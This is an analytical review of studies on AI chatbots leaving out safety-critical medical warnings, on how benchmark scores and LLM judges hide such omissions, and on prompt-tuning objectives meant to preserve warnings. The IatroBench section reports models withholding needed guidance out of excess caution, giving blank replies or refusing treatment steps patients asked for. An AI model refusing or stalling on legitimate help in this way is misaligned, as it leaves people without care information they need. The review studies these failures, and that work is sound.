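NOHARM uses doctors' questions, which contain far more clinical detail than most patients would provide. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4, on 42 questions that patients might ask about diabetic kidney disease. They used the chatbots' public websites in June and July 2026 and added no instructions. Five clinicians, who did not know which chatbot had written which answer, judged the answers against a prepared list of essential content and important errors.

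A majority of the clinicians considered 30 of the 252 answers (11.9%) potentially unsafe. The number ranged from 3 of 42 for ChatGPT to 7 of 42 for Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, but differences of this size could easily be chance. Two kidney specialists then sorted the unsafe answers by their main problem:

| Main problem | Answers |
|---|---|
| Incomplete information about a drug's use, monitoring or side effects | 9 |
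| Fluid advice not adapted to the patient | 6 |
| Rigid numerical or dietary rules | 4 |
| Too much reassurance, or misread test results | 4 |
| Unsupported claims about causes or the likely course of the disease | 4 |
| Wrong criteria for diagnosis or referral | 3 |

Incomplete drug information was the most common problem, but it made only 3.6% of all answers unsafe. Some of the other problems were also partly omissions. Doubao gave daily fluid limits for each stage of the disease, some as low as 600 to 800 millilitres, without first finding out how much urine the patient was passing or whether they had heart failure or needed dialysis. Those limits might suit some patients, but a reader couldn't tell from the answer whether they applied. DeepSeek described an early fall in kidney function after starting a protective drug as a "good sign", which could lead a patient to ignore a real decline.

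The specialists rated none of the potential harms above moderate. Yu and colleagues asked each question only once, so they could not tell whether a chatbot would repeat an omission.

An older study found missing information much more often. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues collected 888 answers from four chatbots in late 2024. Physicians judged that 18% to 22% of the answers, depending on the chatbot, lacked a critical fact or piece of advice. The share they considered unsafe varied more, from 5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to over 13% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Switching from GPT-4o to Claude would have reduced unsafe answers by more than half but hardly reduced missing information.

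Several of the missing facts applied only to certain patients. Google's Gemini suggested potassium-rich foods when asked how to lower blood pressure quickly, but did not warn that these can be dangerous for people with chronic kidney disease. When asked about breastfeeding after surgery, Meta's Llama said most pain medicines are safe but did not warn that opioids can slow a baby's breathing. All four chatbots did badly on a question about bleeding in pregnancy, where the right advice depends on how far along the pregnancy is.

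The figures of about 20% and 3.6% count different things, so the drop between them doesn't show progress. The 2024 study's questions covered all of primary care, and physicians marked any answer that lacked something critical, whereas the 3.6% includes only answers that a majority of clinicians had already judged unsafe. Only one physician graded each answer in the 2024 study. Newer models have also replaced the chatbots it tested, so its rates are mainly of historical interest.

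The highest omission rates come from studies that grade answers against a checklist. *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses* examined advice about sedation for medical procedures and found that answers left out an average of 75% of the safety items. ChatGPT left out 81%, Microsoft's Copilot 75% and Gemini 69%. Commonly missing items included the need to fast beforehand and the warning signs that should send a patient to a doctor afterwards. These gaps are serious, but the grading method may partly explain why the figure is so high. If graders hold every answer to the whole checklist, an accurate reply to a narrow question will appear to omit most of it. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* reports a milder version of this pattern, with Copilot and Gemini giving highly accurate but only moderately complete answers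 about cancer tablets.

### Missed contraindications and drug interactions

Studies of specific drugs are smaller, but they record which warnings were missing. In *Comparative Analysis of Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems in Solving Clinical Pharmacy Problems*, researchers asked eight AI systems to review prescriptions. One prescription was for levofloxacin, a quinolone antibiotic, for a 16-year-old with a dental abscess. The researchers applied the rule that quinolones are contraindicated under the age of 18, and three of the eight systems failed to point this out.

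A harder prescription, for a man with tuberculosis and an inflamed optic nerve, included ethambutol, a tuberculosis drug that can worsen eyesight in such patients. Only two systems, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1, identified the problem. Both contraindications depended on facts stated in the prescription, so a lack of information about the patient can't explain the failures. The systems might have lacked the drug knowledge or failed to connect it to the patient. Two prescriptions are too few to estimate how often systems miss contraindications.

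*Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) catalogues individual mistakes, including several missing drug warnings. In one, the model discussed starting the antidepressant bupropion with a first-time user but left out the boxed warning about suicidal thoughts. In another, it recommended the antidepressant sertraline without mentioning alcohol. A third answer recommended blood tests for someone on carbamazepine, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, but did not describe the symptoms of its life-threatening side effects, so the patient might have the tests done and still not recognise a dangerous rash. These examples closely fit the definition of a safety-critical omission, but a catalogue of mistakes can't show how often they happen.

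A study of drug interactions comes closer to measuring a rate of omission. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, gave GPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive care patients in September 2025. They asked it to report only major or contraindicated interactions, and compared its reports with UpToDate, a commercial reference that doctors use. GPT-5 missed 25 (30%) of the 84 interactions for which UpToDate advises considering a change of treatment.

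GPT-5 also warned far too often. UpToDate listed no interaction for 349 of its 726 alerts. A long list of warnings is therefore no evidence that the important ones are included. It may also make an omission harder to notice, because a doctor who sees seven alerts for one patient has little reason to suspect that an eighth is missing.

The exact figures deserve some caution. Ceylan and colleagues report that UpToDate listed a median of zero interactions per patient, but that 84 of the 101 patients had at least one serious interaction, and these can't both be true. Their headline sensitivity of 69.8% concerns whether GPT-5 and UpToDate put a patient's interactions in the same severity category, not how many interactions GPT-5 found.

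### Pregnancy and breastfeeding

The evidence on drugs in pregnancy is thinner, and the study that most directly counted missing warnings used a now-obsolete model. Cornelison, Axon and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of ChatGPT-3.5*, asked GPT-3.5 whether each of 87 common non-prescription drugs was safe in pregnancy. When checked against UpToDate, 8 of the answers (9%) left out important situations in which a pregnant woman should avoid the drug. The answer on acetaminophen (paracetamol), for example, did not mention that taking it late in pregnancy might cause a blood vessel near the baby's heart to close too early.

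That example also shows how hard it is to decide what counts as a critical omission. Cornelison and colleagues describe the evidence for this risk as recent, and GPT-3.5's training data ended in January 2022. The study's two groups of reviewers agreed only modestly on safety (0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The questions were also easier than the ACE inhibitor case, because every question mentioned pregnancy and asked about safety, so the model only had to recall the risk. A woman who asks how to treat her headache or blood pressure may mention pregnancy in passing, or not at all, and the model then has to recognise that pregnancy matters.

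*Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* comes closer to that situation. A 23-year-old woman wrote that she might be pregnant and was taking acne medication, and asked two models to help her improve her question. GPT-4o asked for details of the medication because of the possible harm in pregnancy. OpenBioLLM-70B, a model specialised in medicine, mentioned a missed period, home tests and contraception but not the acne drug, which was isotretinoin and can cause severe birth defects. OpenBioLLM's reply was 75 words long and GPT-4o's was 279, but a single exchange can't show whether length made the difference.

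Other results are more reassuring. In *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness*, rheumatologists rated advice from four models on family planning, pregnancy and breastfeeding for women with inflammatory rheumatic diseases. They rated all four similarly high for safety, but completeness differed significantly, with DeepSeek and ChatGPT ahead of Gemini and Grok. The less complete answers may have lacked only details that did not affect safety, or the rheumatologists may have based their safety ratings more on harmful statements than on omissions.

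*Beyond accuracy* (Zhao, Zhang and Liu, 2026) compared ChatGPT 5.5 with DeepSeek V3, an older model, on health advice for women who had recently given birth. On 30 questions based on guidelines, ChatGPT scored higher for correctness, but DeepSeek scored higher for completeness and safety. When the models answered real questions from 120 women, clinicians rated ChatGPT higher on all three. How much a model leaves out may therefore depend on how people ask, and a test that uses only guideline-based questions could identify the wrong model as the more complete one.

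A more targeted test would change one fact about a patient and check whether the advice changes. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) describes such a benchmark. It uses drug-safety rules that depend on a fact such as pregnancy, age or kidney function, and includes pairs of cases in which changing that fact changes the correct answer. These pairs could distinguish models that apply a contraindication to the patient from those that give everyone the same answer. But each question is about medication safety and comes with a set of possible answers, so a model could choose correctly and still fail to volunteer the warning when a patient asks an open question.

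### How clinicians compare

Clinicians leave things out too, and in one direct comparison they did so more than the models. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, used 507 short cases written by Kenyan nurses. They compared answers from Kenyan doctors with answers that five models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, had given in mid-2025. Family physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them. Higher scores are better in every row:

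| What the physicians rated | Doctors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Including all critical information | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| Agreement with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Limited severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Avoiding irrelevant content | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

The doctors' lowest score was for including all critical information. Mwaniki and colleagues estimate that a doctor's answer had an 11% chance of scoring 4 or more on this measure, compared with over 90% for each model.

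But the comparison was unequal. The doctors wrote by hand, and their answers had a median length of 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. The doctors were told to answer as if advising a nurse, so they could reasonably leave out what any nurse would know, but the models' prompt cast them as a professor of primary healthcare. More than half the doctors had less than a year's experience. The raters often disagreed with each other, and may have guessed from length and style which answers came from a model.

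The longer answers didn't contain noticeably more irrelevant material, so the models seem to have used much of the extra space well. But if much of their advantage came from length, a prompt tuned for brevity could remove it. It would be useful to test them with a 100-word limit.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied real consultations instead of written cases. Clinicians at sixteen Kenyan clinics could press a button in their electronic records to get advice from GPT-4o about the patient they were seeing. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful active recommendations in 115 (7.8%).

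This figure is meant to measure errors of commission, so it is not comparable with the omission rates above. In practice, the reviewers mixed the two kinds of error. They recorded inappropriate drugs in 54 of the consultations, but also 37 consultations in which the model had left out a critical possible diagnosis. Agweyu and colleagues audited the cases that reviewers had classed as major and found that most involved omissions. For example, the model had endorsed a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes instead of objecting to it.

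In one of the gaps they describe, the model did not suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right side of her abdomen, which can be a sign of a pregnancy outside the womb. They also describe a case of what they call prompt overfitting, in which the advice reflected the wording of the prompt rather than what the patient needed. But they studied only one of the system's prompts and didn't test whether different wording would have prevented this error.

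The clinicians' own notes had more problems than the model's advice. Reviewers found safety concerns in 547 (37%) of the notes clinicians wrote before consulting the model, and 230 of those 547 lacked a critical possible diagnosis. The model's advice led clinicians to remove or reduce a risk in 118 consultations. In another 362, the model gave helpful guidance but the clinician continued with a potentially harmful plan. Clinicians were more receptive to harmful advice, at least partly following 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations.

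## Why do overall scores fail to show these omissions?

An overall score can stay high even when answers lack a critical warning. Points for other content may offset the omission, and the test may include few patients who need the warning. Sometimes no scoring criterion covers the warning, or the judge doesn't notice it is missing. A model that omits the warning only occasionally may also happen to include it during the test.

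### How HealthBench turns criteria into a score

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of health advice. It has 5,000 conversations that end with a message from the user, and the model writes the next reply. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a Chinese medical benchmark, counts 48,562 criteria in the HealthBench rubrics, with a median of 11 per conversation. Physicians wrote them all. A criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes bad advice, according to TechRound. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria the reply meets. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains that the score compares the resulting total with the maximum:

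score = (points for good content − penalties for bad content) / maximum possible points

The overall score is the average over the conversations.

Suppose a pregnant woman asks about a medicine she already takes. The rubric for her question has 60 points, and 8 of them are for stating that the drug is contraindicated in pregnancy. An answer that omits the contraindication but covers everything else scores 52 points, or 87%. A second answer includes the contraindication but omits 10 points' worth of advice on diet and home monitoring, and scores 50 points, or 83%. The dangerous answer ranks higher, even though the contraindication is worth nearly the maximum for a single criterion.

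A penalty can reverse the ranking. If the rubric also deducted 10 points for discussing the drug without the warning, the first answer would drop to 42 of 60, or 70%. *WHBench* (2026), a women's health benchmark, uses this kind of penalty. One of its safety criteria adds 6 points if the answer passes and deducts 5 if it fails, while a formatting failure deducts only 1. This makes it harder for a polished but dangerous answer to score well, although points from other criteria could still outweigh the penalty.

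HealthBench scores reflect omissions. Completeness accounts for nearly 40% of the criteria and correlates with the overall score more closely than any other quality, according to BiopharmaTrend's *OpenAI introduces open benchmark to assess AI performance in realistic healthcare scenarios*. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports that when the developers of a medical model examined its failures on HealthBench, they found mostly omitted points rather than penalties. A low score is therefore often a sign that answers leave things out, but it doesn't show whether they lack a pregnancy warning or a few lifestyle tips.

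The same developers also saw an average improve while some answers got much worse. They trained the model to include more of the points it had been omitting, and its score rose from 0.503 to 0.601 on HealthBench Professional, a newer version of the test, and from 0.222 to 0.332 on a set of hard conversations. But on the "degraded subset" of each, scores fell by 0.252 and 0.508 respectively. They discarded the new version, which a developer who looked only at the averages would have kept. However, they had changed the model's training rather than its prompt, and if they picked the subset because its scores had fallen, some decline was inevitable.

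### The current version and its results

A HealthBench score depends heavily on which conversations and criteria are used. In results that OpenAI published with its gpt-oss models, GPT-4o scored 32.0% on the full test, 0.0% on the 1,000 hardest conversations and 88.7% on HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that at least two physicians had validated. None of these scores measures how often GPT-4o's answers contained the necessary warnings.

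OpenAI introduced HealthBench Professional in April 2026 to test replies to clinicians. It has 525 cases and adjusts scores for answer length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). About a third of the cases come from physicians who were looking for weaknesses, and the hardest conversations are overrepresented by a factor of 3.5, according to Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 on its own. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7.

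LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional* lists scores of 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.2 for Cura 1T as of July 2026. No public scores appear to exist for the GPT-6 generation.

Small differences between such scores mean little if the judges differ. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a way to build medical models, used Google's Gemma-4-31B as the judge instead of GPT-4.1 and reported a score for gpt-oss-120b on HealthBench Consensus that was 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's. The UK AI Security Institute's *HealthBench*, a public program for running the test, uses GPT-4o mini as the default judge. It also leaves out separate results by theme and by quality, such as completeness, unless a developer changes the settings.

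### When few patients need the warning

Suppose that 25 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations call for a particular pregnancy warning, and that leaving it out costs 8 of 60 points each time. If a new prompt made the model drop the warning from all 25, the overall score would fall by

25 × (8/60) / 5,000 = 0.00067

or less than a tenth of a percentage point. That is far smaller than the 6.4-point difference after the change of judge. A developer would have no reason to investigate it.

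A very high safety rate can hide the same failure. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*, OpenAI reports that physicians rated 99.6% of responses from its clinician product as safe and accurate. If one response in 250 needed a certain warning and the product never gave it, the rate could still be 99.6%. There is no evidence that the failures are concentrated in this way, but the overall rate can't rule it out.

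*Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* argues that a single score at the end of a long conversation doesn't show developers which turn or decision went wrong. To find individual mistakes, the researchers had one model play a patient and another a doctor, then had LLM judges score the conversation on many separate dimensions. In one conversation, the patient took ibuprofen and the model playing the doctor suggested an SSRI antidepressant. It reported no major interactions, although the combination raises the risk of bleeding in the stomach or gut.

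The researchers turned each mistake into a short, self-contained question and kept the questions on which GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the mistake. At least one model repeated 3,390 of the 7,010 mistakes, including 524 of the 791 that involved contraindications. Medical experts then confirmed 211 distinct mistakes among the 299 they checked, so the automatic process also produced many false ones.

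GPT-5.2 did best overall, answering 53% of the confirmed questions correctly, compared with 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. But on the 34 questions about educating and warning patients about medicines, Opus answered 18 correctly and GPT-5.2 only 11. A difference of seven questions could be chance, and the researchers had selected questions that a leading model had already got wrong. Even so, someone choosing a model to give drug warnings should look at the results for warnings before the overall score.

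### When the rubric doesn't mention the warning

An answer that omits a warning can still earn full marks if the rubric omits it too. This may happen more often when a language model writes the rubric. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks with a known set of correct answers, such as all the words in a list that contain a double letter. The models were much better at judging whether a given item belonged in the set than at producing the whole set, and most of their errors were omissions. Having a model review the lists didn't help much. Models detected wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones, or about three times as often after subtracting false alarms.

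These tasks weren't medical, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. Reasoning nearly closed the gap for GPT-5.1 when a simple rule defined the set. But no simple rule generates every warning a patient might need, so a model that omits a contraindication from its advice could plausibly omit it when writing a rubric too.

Scoring answers by broad categories of harm can leave omissions just as hard to find. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had Ministral-14B, a small open model, answer 3,000 questions from three medical datasets. Five models then scored each answer from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm: informational, social, psychological, autonomy, economic, privacy and epistemic. An answer counted as critical if the median of the five scores reached 0.4 for any kind of harm. Critical answers made up 13.4% of those for MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions,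 compared with 9.0% for MedMCQA and 2.9% for PubMedQA.

Omissions have no category of their own. Incomplete clinical information counts as informational harm, as do false facts and invented evidence, so readers can't tell from a critical rating whether the answer contained something wrong or lacked something important. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa also excluded 151 blank answers, which are complete omissions, from the analysis.

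The scoring rule prevents good results in one category from cancelling harm in another. An answer that scores 0.8 for informational harm and zero in every other category counts as critical, even though its weighted average over the seven categories is only 0.20. But the final score is the median of five jurors' scores, so a harm is missed unless at least three of them score it highly. If two jurors give a missing warning 0.8 and the other three give it 0.1, the final score is 0.1. One of the jurors, Ministral-14B, was also grading its own answers.

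### What IatroBench found about rubrics

IatroBench scores omissions and commissions separately. Gringras, a physician, wrote 60 scenarios in areas such as emergencies, medicines and mental health, including six controls in which caution is the right response. Omission harm is scored from 0, for an answer that gives the user a workable way forward, to 4, for a complete failure to engage. Commission harm is scored from 0 to 3, where 3 means potentially lethal advice. Six models answered each scenario ten times, for a total of 3,600 responses.

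Each response received a score from a primary judge, Gemini 3 Flash. For a smaller set of responses, Claude Opus 4.6 also carried out what Gringras calls a structured evaluation. It checked a list of six to eight critical actions for the scenario before scoring the harm. These are the averages from the structured evaluation:

| Model | Omission harm (0–4) | Responses with omission harm of 2 or more (%) | Commission harm (0–3) |
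|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.28 | 97.7 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 24.0 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.87 | 15.9 | 0.27 |
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 16.7 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.85 | 15.9 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 13.6 | 0.16 |

GPT-5.2 ranks safest on commission harm alone but has the second-highest omission harm. Blank responses explain much of the difference. In the main run, 86 of its 600 responses were blank, and nearly all of these had used up the 2,048-token limit. A blank response contains no bad advice, so it gets a perfect commission score. Without the blanks, GPT-5.2's average omission harm was 0.64, the lowest of any model.

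Forty-four of the scenarios form 22 pairs, each with one version from a patient and one from a doctor. As described earlier, models left out more when the patient asked, though the size of the gap depended on the judge. The gap was mainly in critical actions likely to conflict with a model's safety training, such as giving a schedule for cutting down a sedative. On these, the models scored 68.9% with patients and 82.0% with doctors. On the other critical actions, the scores were almost the same, at 71.2% and 72.9%. These figures come from only eight of the pairs, and the structured evaluation graded each action only once.

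The two scoring methods disagreed widely about omissions. Of 551 responses that scored at least 1 for omission harm in the structured evaluation, 477 (86.6%) got a zero from the primary judge. The judge gave a zero to all ten of Opus's responses in the alprazolam case, although only the five for the psychiatrist contained a schedule.

Gringras attributes the disagreement to the judge's rubric, which caps omission harm at 1 if the answer offers "at least one concrete, actionable path forward". Advice to go to an emergency department usually qualifies, even if the patient asked for something else and didn't get it. The structured evaluation has no such rule. Gringras and a second physician then scored 100 responses with the judge's rubric. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Gringras's agreement with the judge was 0.57, almost the same as the 0.58 between the two physicians. The second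 physician agreed with the judge more closely, at 0.75. So the judge seems to have applied the rubric much as a physician would, and a better judge with the same rubric would probably miss the same omissions.

However, the rubric is probably only part of the explanation. Opus used the same rubric and still scored omission harm half a point higher on average than the primary judge did. The structured evaluation could also be too strict. Only seven responses were scored by both the physicians and the structured evaluation, and on these the physicians' averages were 0.14 and 0.00, while the structured evaluation's was 1.43. The 86.6% is therefore a rate of disagreement between two methods, not the share of real omissions that the judge missed.

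The scenarios also limit what the results imply about tuning. Gringras chose cases in which the patient's need conflicts with a model's likely caution, and kept those that had triggered caution in at least four models during pilot tests. In these cases, the model typically omits a treatment step. A model whose prompt is tuned for effectiveness would be more likely to give the treatment step in full but omit a warning, such as one about pregnancy. A test that only penalised excessive caution could reward that prompt.

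### When the judge doesn't notice what is absent

Language models detect missing text less reliably than added text. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its elements, such as lines of a poem, removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The best average F1 score was 71%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers inserted extra lines instead, the three models they tested scored at least 86%, and nearly 100% on poems.

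Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss omissions because attention, the mechanism by which a model relates pieces of text to each other, has nothing to attend to in a gap. In support of this, scores improved by 35.7% on average when they put a marker wherever text was missing. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a single absent warning may be especially hard to detect. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may compare two documents much better, but a judge of medical advice usually has no complete answer to compare with.

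Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied a more realistic version of the problem. They gave judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a clinical note about it. Some notes omitted one fact from the consultation, and others contained an added or altered fact. They then compared each flawed note's score with that of a correct version. With ties counted as half, the eight judge designs they tested scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs with an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with an omission, where chance would give 50%.

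In practice, a judge sees one note and must decide whether to flag it. Of the eight judge designs, the best one that gave numerical scores flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of complete notes. Asking the judge eight times or telling it to check for completeness slightly improved the comparison between pairs, but not enough to make the flags useful. Three GEPA searches for a better judge prompt also produced no reliable improvement.

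Having the judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped much more. A system that did this in separate steps flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. One of the GEPA searches had produced a prompt with the same procedure, but the judge had no room to reason during the search. With a larger reasoning budget, that prompt flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones, so it still missed nearly two-thirds of the omissions. A judge from a different model family did better than the original eight designs on single notes, so the exact rates depend on the model.

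A rubric similarly makes the judge's task easier by specifying what to look for. If the question is only "Is the answer safe and complete?", the judge has to work out which warnings the answer needs, whereas a rubric can include "Does the answer state that the drug is contraindicated in pregnancy?" Even with specific criteria, the judge that Ren chose for the midwives' assistant still passed about a third of those that physicians considered unmet. A rubric also helps only with warnings that somebody included in it.

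### When one run looks fine

A model may give a warning on one run and omit it on the next. In a scenario about rationing insulin, GPT-5.2 gave the doctor a blank response nine times out of ten and what Gringras calls a clinically excellent one the other time, so a single test could have produced either result. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that frontier models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but performance dropped by a third in the worst case. Those models are now old. Wang and colleagues saw the same kind of drop when they took the worst of several answers to each question.

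Passing a test a few times is weak evidence that a model will reliably include a warning. If the model includes it in all of ten runs, the true omission rate could still be as high as 26%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. It takes about 60 runs without an omission to bring that limit below 5%.

Some omissions recur from run to run. Cura 1T's developers found that the best of several answers from their starting model scored little better than the average, so most of its omissions probably recurred. More runs would have revealed few new problems, so a breakdown by type of omission would have been more useful.

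### The case for overall scores

Developers still need overall scores. A hospital that has to choose one model, or a program that has to choose one of fifty prompts, can't easily act on hundreds of separate results. Scores for small subgroups are also noisy, and someone who searches through enough of them will find one that got worse by chance.

Overall scores can also track safety when a model improves generally. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant scored substantially higher than GPT-5.3 Instant on a combination of health tests. In a separate comparison of 3,500 responses, physicians found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed red flags, missed a need for referral, and failed to ask for necessary context less often than older models did. These failures, which are largely omissions, declined as the overall score rose.

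OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and it compared models, not prompts. A new model may know more and reason better, which should help with most kinds of question. Changing the prompt gives the same model different priorities, so it is more likely to improve some answers and make others worse. The correlation between overall scores and safety across models is therefore only weak evidence that a prompt change that raises the overall score will also improve safety.

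### What to report with the overall score

A developer can keep the overall score and report a few other results beside it. Suppose two prompts produce these hypothetical results on 5,000 conversations, of which 400 need a critical warning and 25 of those need one about pregnancy:

| Result | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 60.0% | 60.9% |
| Critical warnings given, one run | 368 of 400 (92%) | 352 of 400 (88%) |
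| Pregnancy warnings given, one run | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Pregnancy warnings given in all of ten runs | 18 of 25 | 2 of 25 |

Prompt B has the higher overall score. The second row suggests a modest loss of safety, but only the third row shows that nearly all of that loss falls on pregnant patients. Even Prompt A gives the warning consistently in fewer than three-quarters of the cases (last row).

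The second row depends on separating critical warnings from minor ones, so someone has to grade their severity beforehand. Severity weights like those in NOHARM count a critical omission more heavily, but a weighted total still doesn't show which warning is missing. Another approach is to pass an answer only if it meets every requirement. *InclusionMed* describes one such test, PhysicianBench, which covers work with electronic health records and counts a case as a success only if the model passes all its checkpoints. The 100 cases have 670 checkpoints in total, so a model that passed 95% of the checkpoints would succeed in only about 71% of cases if its failures were independent. This all-or-nothing rule stops points earned elsewhere from making up for an omission, but like Han and Kim's in-loop gate, it punishes trivial faults as harshly as serious ones.

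The pregnancy rows need more cases than a random sample will usually provide. With 23 warnings in 25 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 98%. A developer can add pregnancy cases, much as OpenAI added hard conversations to HealthBench Professional, and leave them out of the overall average if that average is meant to represent ordinary use. The report should also include how often the judge passes answers that physicians would fail on the same criterion. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether 92% means that the model usually gives the warning or that the judge often passes answers that lack it.

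## Can the tuning objective be changed so that warnings survive?

A prompt search is more likely to keep a warning if losing it lowers the score used to choose the prompt. A developer can give the warning its own weight in the objective, which is called constraint weighting, or reject every prompt whose answers omit the warning too often. Both approaches have worked for other requirements, such as limits on needless refusals, but there seems to be no published test of either on missing medical warnings.

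### A fixed weight

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, a new prompt added 0.01 to the score on 980 ordinary cases and lost 0.30 on each of the 20 that needed a warning. Suppose that each of those 20 cases now counts w times. The new prompt changes the total score by

980 × 0.01 − w × 20 × 0.30 = 9.8 − 6w

so the old prompt wins if w is above 1.63. If only 5 of the 1,000 cases need the warning, the change is

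995 × 0.01 − w × 5 × 0.30 = 9.95 − 1.5w

and w has to be above 6.63. A weight of 3 would therefore keep the warning with one test set and lose it with the other, even though each patient is in the same danger. The rarer the danger, the larger the weight it needs.

Measuring the warning separately removes most of this problem. Let m(p) be the miss rate of prompt p, meaning the share of relevant cases in which the answer lacks the warning. The search then maximises

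J(p) = S(p) − λ × m(p)

where S(p) is the overall score and λ is the weight. In the example, the miss rate rises from 0 to 1 if the old prompt always produced the warning and the new one never does. The overall score rises by only 0.0038 with 20 relevant cases and by 0.0085 with five, so a λ of 0.01 is enough to keep the old prompt either way.

Preventing the partial loss of a warning takes a larger weight λ. If a new prompt adds 0.02 to the overall score but omits the warning for 5% of the patients who need it, λ has to be above 0.4 for the search to reject that prompt. A developer who picks λ before the search can't know which of these trade-offs will come up.

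Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, used a fixed weighted sum to tune the program code around a model, including its prompts and the steps that check its answers. Their score was

R = accuracy + 1.0 × safety − λ_t × tokens

where saving 1,000 tokens was worth one percentage point of accuracy. Safety meant refusing requests that would be dangerous for a particular user while still helping with harmless ones. This resembles a contraindication because the danger depends on the person, but the correct response was a refusal and not a warning.

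The resulting system scored 0.781 for safety, compared with 0.569 for a similar system that searched for accuracy alone. Its average accuracy was also higher, at 0.539 versus 0.478. The weighting probably explains only part of the safety gain. The system also used written safety guidance and scored 0.716 without it, while TextGrad reached 0.747 by rewriting prompts alone.

*Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues, 2026) tests an equally weighted sum of accuracy and stability on clinical tasks, though not on medical advice. The models read patient records and answered questions such as which type of multiple sclerosis a note documented. The paper measures stability by rewording the prompt without changing its meaning and counting how many answers flip.

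Compared with tuning for accuracy alone, the combined objective reduced flips in eight of nine combinations of task and model. It also reduced accuracy in seven of them. In the most extreme case, Llama 4 Maverick's flip rate fell from 30.9% to 3.6%, but its accuracy on a yes-or-no question fell from 63.3% to 52.7%. Each run used only 50 examples, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

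A medical prompt that never produces the pregnancy warning is perfectly stable, just as a model that answers "yes" to everything never changes its answer. Stability could still be useful alongside a separate measure of warnings, because hospitals often edit a vendor's prompt and a stability term might favour prompts whose warnings survive small edits.

### A penalty that starts at a limit

A fixed weight rewards every further drop in the miss rate, which may push the search towards prompts that attach warnings to everything. A threshold penalty applies only when the miss rate is above a limit τ:

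J(p) = S(p) − λ × max(0, m(p) − τ)

If the limit on omissions is 5%, a prompt that omits the warning in 1 of 20 relevant cases receives no penalty, while one that omits it in all 20 receives a penalty of 0.95λ.

*Lark* (2025), which describes a way to evolve strategies for AI agents, uses a similar rule for length. A strategy that uses more tokens than a target loses part of its score in proportion to the excess. The penalty is deliberately soft so that a long strategy can still win if it is good enough. A soft penalty makes sense for length but is risky for contraindications, because a large enough improvement elsewhere can offset a missing warning, as it can under EMPOWER's fitness rule.

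### Weights that change during the search

Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, describe a method that adjusts the weights as it goes. The weight of a requirement rises while the leading prompt violates it and falls once the prompt complies. The developer sets a limit τᵢ for each requirement i, and the search tries to maximise the task score R(p) while keeping each cost Cᵢ(p) at or below its limit. One of the costs could be the miss rate for a warning. Prompts compete on

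J(p) = R(p) − λ₁ × (C₁(p) − τ₁) − λ₂ × (C₂(p) − τ₂) − …

CAPO is a primal-dual method, which means that it alternates between improving the prompts (the primal step) and updating the weights (the dual step). In the main experiments, a search lasted up to six rounds, and each round worked roughly as follows:

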